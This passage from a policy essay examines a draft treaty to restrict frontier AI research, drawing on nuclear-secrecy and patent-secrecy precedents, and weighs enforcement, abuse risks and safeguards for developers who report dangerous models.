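Some researchers who want governments to restrict AI research itself cite the older laws as precedents. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list the Invention Secrecy Act, the born-secret rule, prior restraint and export controls as precedents to study for protecting secret AI methods. Their agenda is mostly a list of open questions, but the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would require governments to ban some research.

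The treaty aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train a large model on scattered computers. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

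Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but argue that limits on computing will fail without one. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, training a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take fewer than 10²², few enough that nobody would have to approve or monitor it. A single breakthrough could shorten that time.

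The precedents support such a ban less than the draft suggests. Scher and colleagues write that the Invention Secrecy Act can stop inventors from using their inventions, but the Act forbids only disclosure, and only after someone has applied for a patent. They also write that the munitions rules prevented broader private development of cryptography until 1996, although the rules covered only exports. The born-secret rule is a closer precedent, but its constitutionality is unsettled.

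A better example of secrecy slowing dangerous research comes from scientists acting voluntarily. Around 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues withheld papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One of these papers, discussed in a history of nuclear secrecy that Mark and Scher cite, reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had rejected graphite because of faulty measurements and chosen heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Publishing the paper might have corrected their mistake. The physicists already feared a German bomb and did not need a government to convince them, whereas AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous their work is.

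Physical obstacles also reinforced nuclear secrecy, since anyone who learned how a bomb worked still needed uranium or plutonium. AI research requires much less equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the methods took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher considers a group of chips that small effectively undetectable.

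Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at a larger scale, which is easier to detect. Scher also expects most people to obey a criminal ban. He guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. But if AI systems take over the research, a secret project will no longer need many human experts who might reveal it. Scher lists 28 possible ways to enforce a ban, including paying whistleblowers, reviewing computer code automatically and checking papers before publication, for which he cites the Invention Secrecy Act.

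A ban could also stop useful work. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible damage outside AI, but a more efficient training method could improve a medical system as well as a general one. The peacetime study of secrecy orders found losses even in technical fields where nobody had received an order, which is a reason to doubt that officials could limit the damage to the research they meant to stop.

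The strongest objections about potential abuse draw on events since the treaty was drafted. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. A president could also favour a company in which his family had invested. Conner has no evidence that either has happened. He accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but objects to secret power without checks. Scher concedes that governments could misuse his methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

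Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny, because superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. This answer depends on superintelligence arriving soon and on somebody being able to control it. Readers who doubt either will worry more about the government's new powers.

The main disagreement is over the size of the danger. The treaty's drafters say many experts put the chance of human extinction at around 10 per cent. If that is right, even a leaky ban that gained a few years could be worth losing a great deal of research, but if the chance is tiny, the same ban would do more harm than good. The history of secrecy orders can help show whether people would keep reporting their discoveries under a ban, though it cannot settle how large the danger is.

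A weakness of the draft treaty is that, in each country, the same agency would build friendly relations with researchers, receive reports of accidental discoveries and impose penalties for banned work. A researcher who stumbled on a forbidden method would have to report it to the body that could punish her. The draft protects whistleblowers much more clearly than people who report themselves. Paying informants would raise q0 and make silence less attractive, but it would not make self-reporting safe.

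### Safeguards for those who report

Time limits reduce C, as in the illustration, but only if agencies cannot keep renewing the control, as they can with secrecy orders. A stricter law could let officials restrict a model for 60 days and require a judge's approval for any extension. Extensions would need to be possible because the danger might last longer, but the agency that imposed the control should not be the one to grant them.

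Compensation also reduces C. If the government reliably paid 60 of the 100 in the illustration, the developer would report, as it would under the time limit. Agencies might use their power more carefully if they had to pay for it. But inventors under secrecy orders have rarely managed to prove their losses, and an AI developer could easily exaggerate its own. A fixed daily payment would avoid years of litigation, though it would overpay some companies and underpay others.

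Judicial review would discourage weak or politically motivated restrictions. If it halved both q1 and q0, reporting would add 5 to the expected cost of control. That equals the benefit in the illustration, so the developer would be indifferent between reporting and not reporting. To help in a case as short as Anthropic's, a court would have to hold a closed hearing within days. The developer should also be able to continue its challenge after officials lift the restriction.

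Limits on how officials may use reports would deal with the ratchet effect most directly. If the government could never restrict a model because of what a developer had told it, q1 would equal q0, and the developer would report in return for any benefit, however small. But no government should promise to ignore a report that a model could help someone start an epidemic. Officials could also claim that they had learned the same thing elsewhere, and the developer would struggle to prove otherwise. It would be easier to keep a narrower promise that officials could use a report to justify a short delay, but not to impose penalties, cancel unrelated contracts or help a competitor.

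Conner proposes that Congress require officials to disclose restrictions, and that it consider giving itself the power to overturn them. He calls the recently introduced Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to deal with some of these issues. Disclosure could be valuable, since publicity helped the Seattle inventors more than the formal appeal did. An override would probably help developers less, because Congress seldom acts within weeks. It would protect developers more if a long restriction lapsed unless Congress voted to continue it.

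Stephenson and colleagues propose a technical solution to Arrow's paradox. Buyer and seller would each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that is meant to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. The seller's agent would reveal the invention there, and the two agents would negotiate. If they agreed on a price, the system would release the payment and the invention together. Otherwise, it would delete everything. In the earlier example, the inventor would receive 70 and the investor 30, because each would get half of the extra 60 that cooperation creates.

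The hardware can fail, so the proposal divides the secret among several providers, and a set number of them would have to collude to steal it. Under the paper's final formula, if three must collude and each has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the system can protect a secret worth about 1.1 times the penalty for theft. If ten must collude, it can protect one worth about 19 times the penalty. A leading AI model may be worth billions, so the penalty would have to be very large. Fines would not deter a government that could order the providers to cooperate. Several people who wrote the paper work for cryptocurrency firms, which have an interest in this kind of technology.

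Such a system could let the government test a model without obtaining its weights, which would reduce the risk of theft or leaks. It could also report only whether the model had passed an agreed danger threshold, so that officials learned nothing else they might later use against the developer. That would make testing safer for developers whose models fell below the threshold, but those whose models exceeded it would still face the ratchet effect, because that result alone could be enough for officials to restrict the model.
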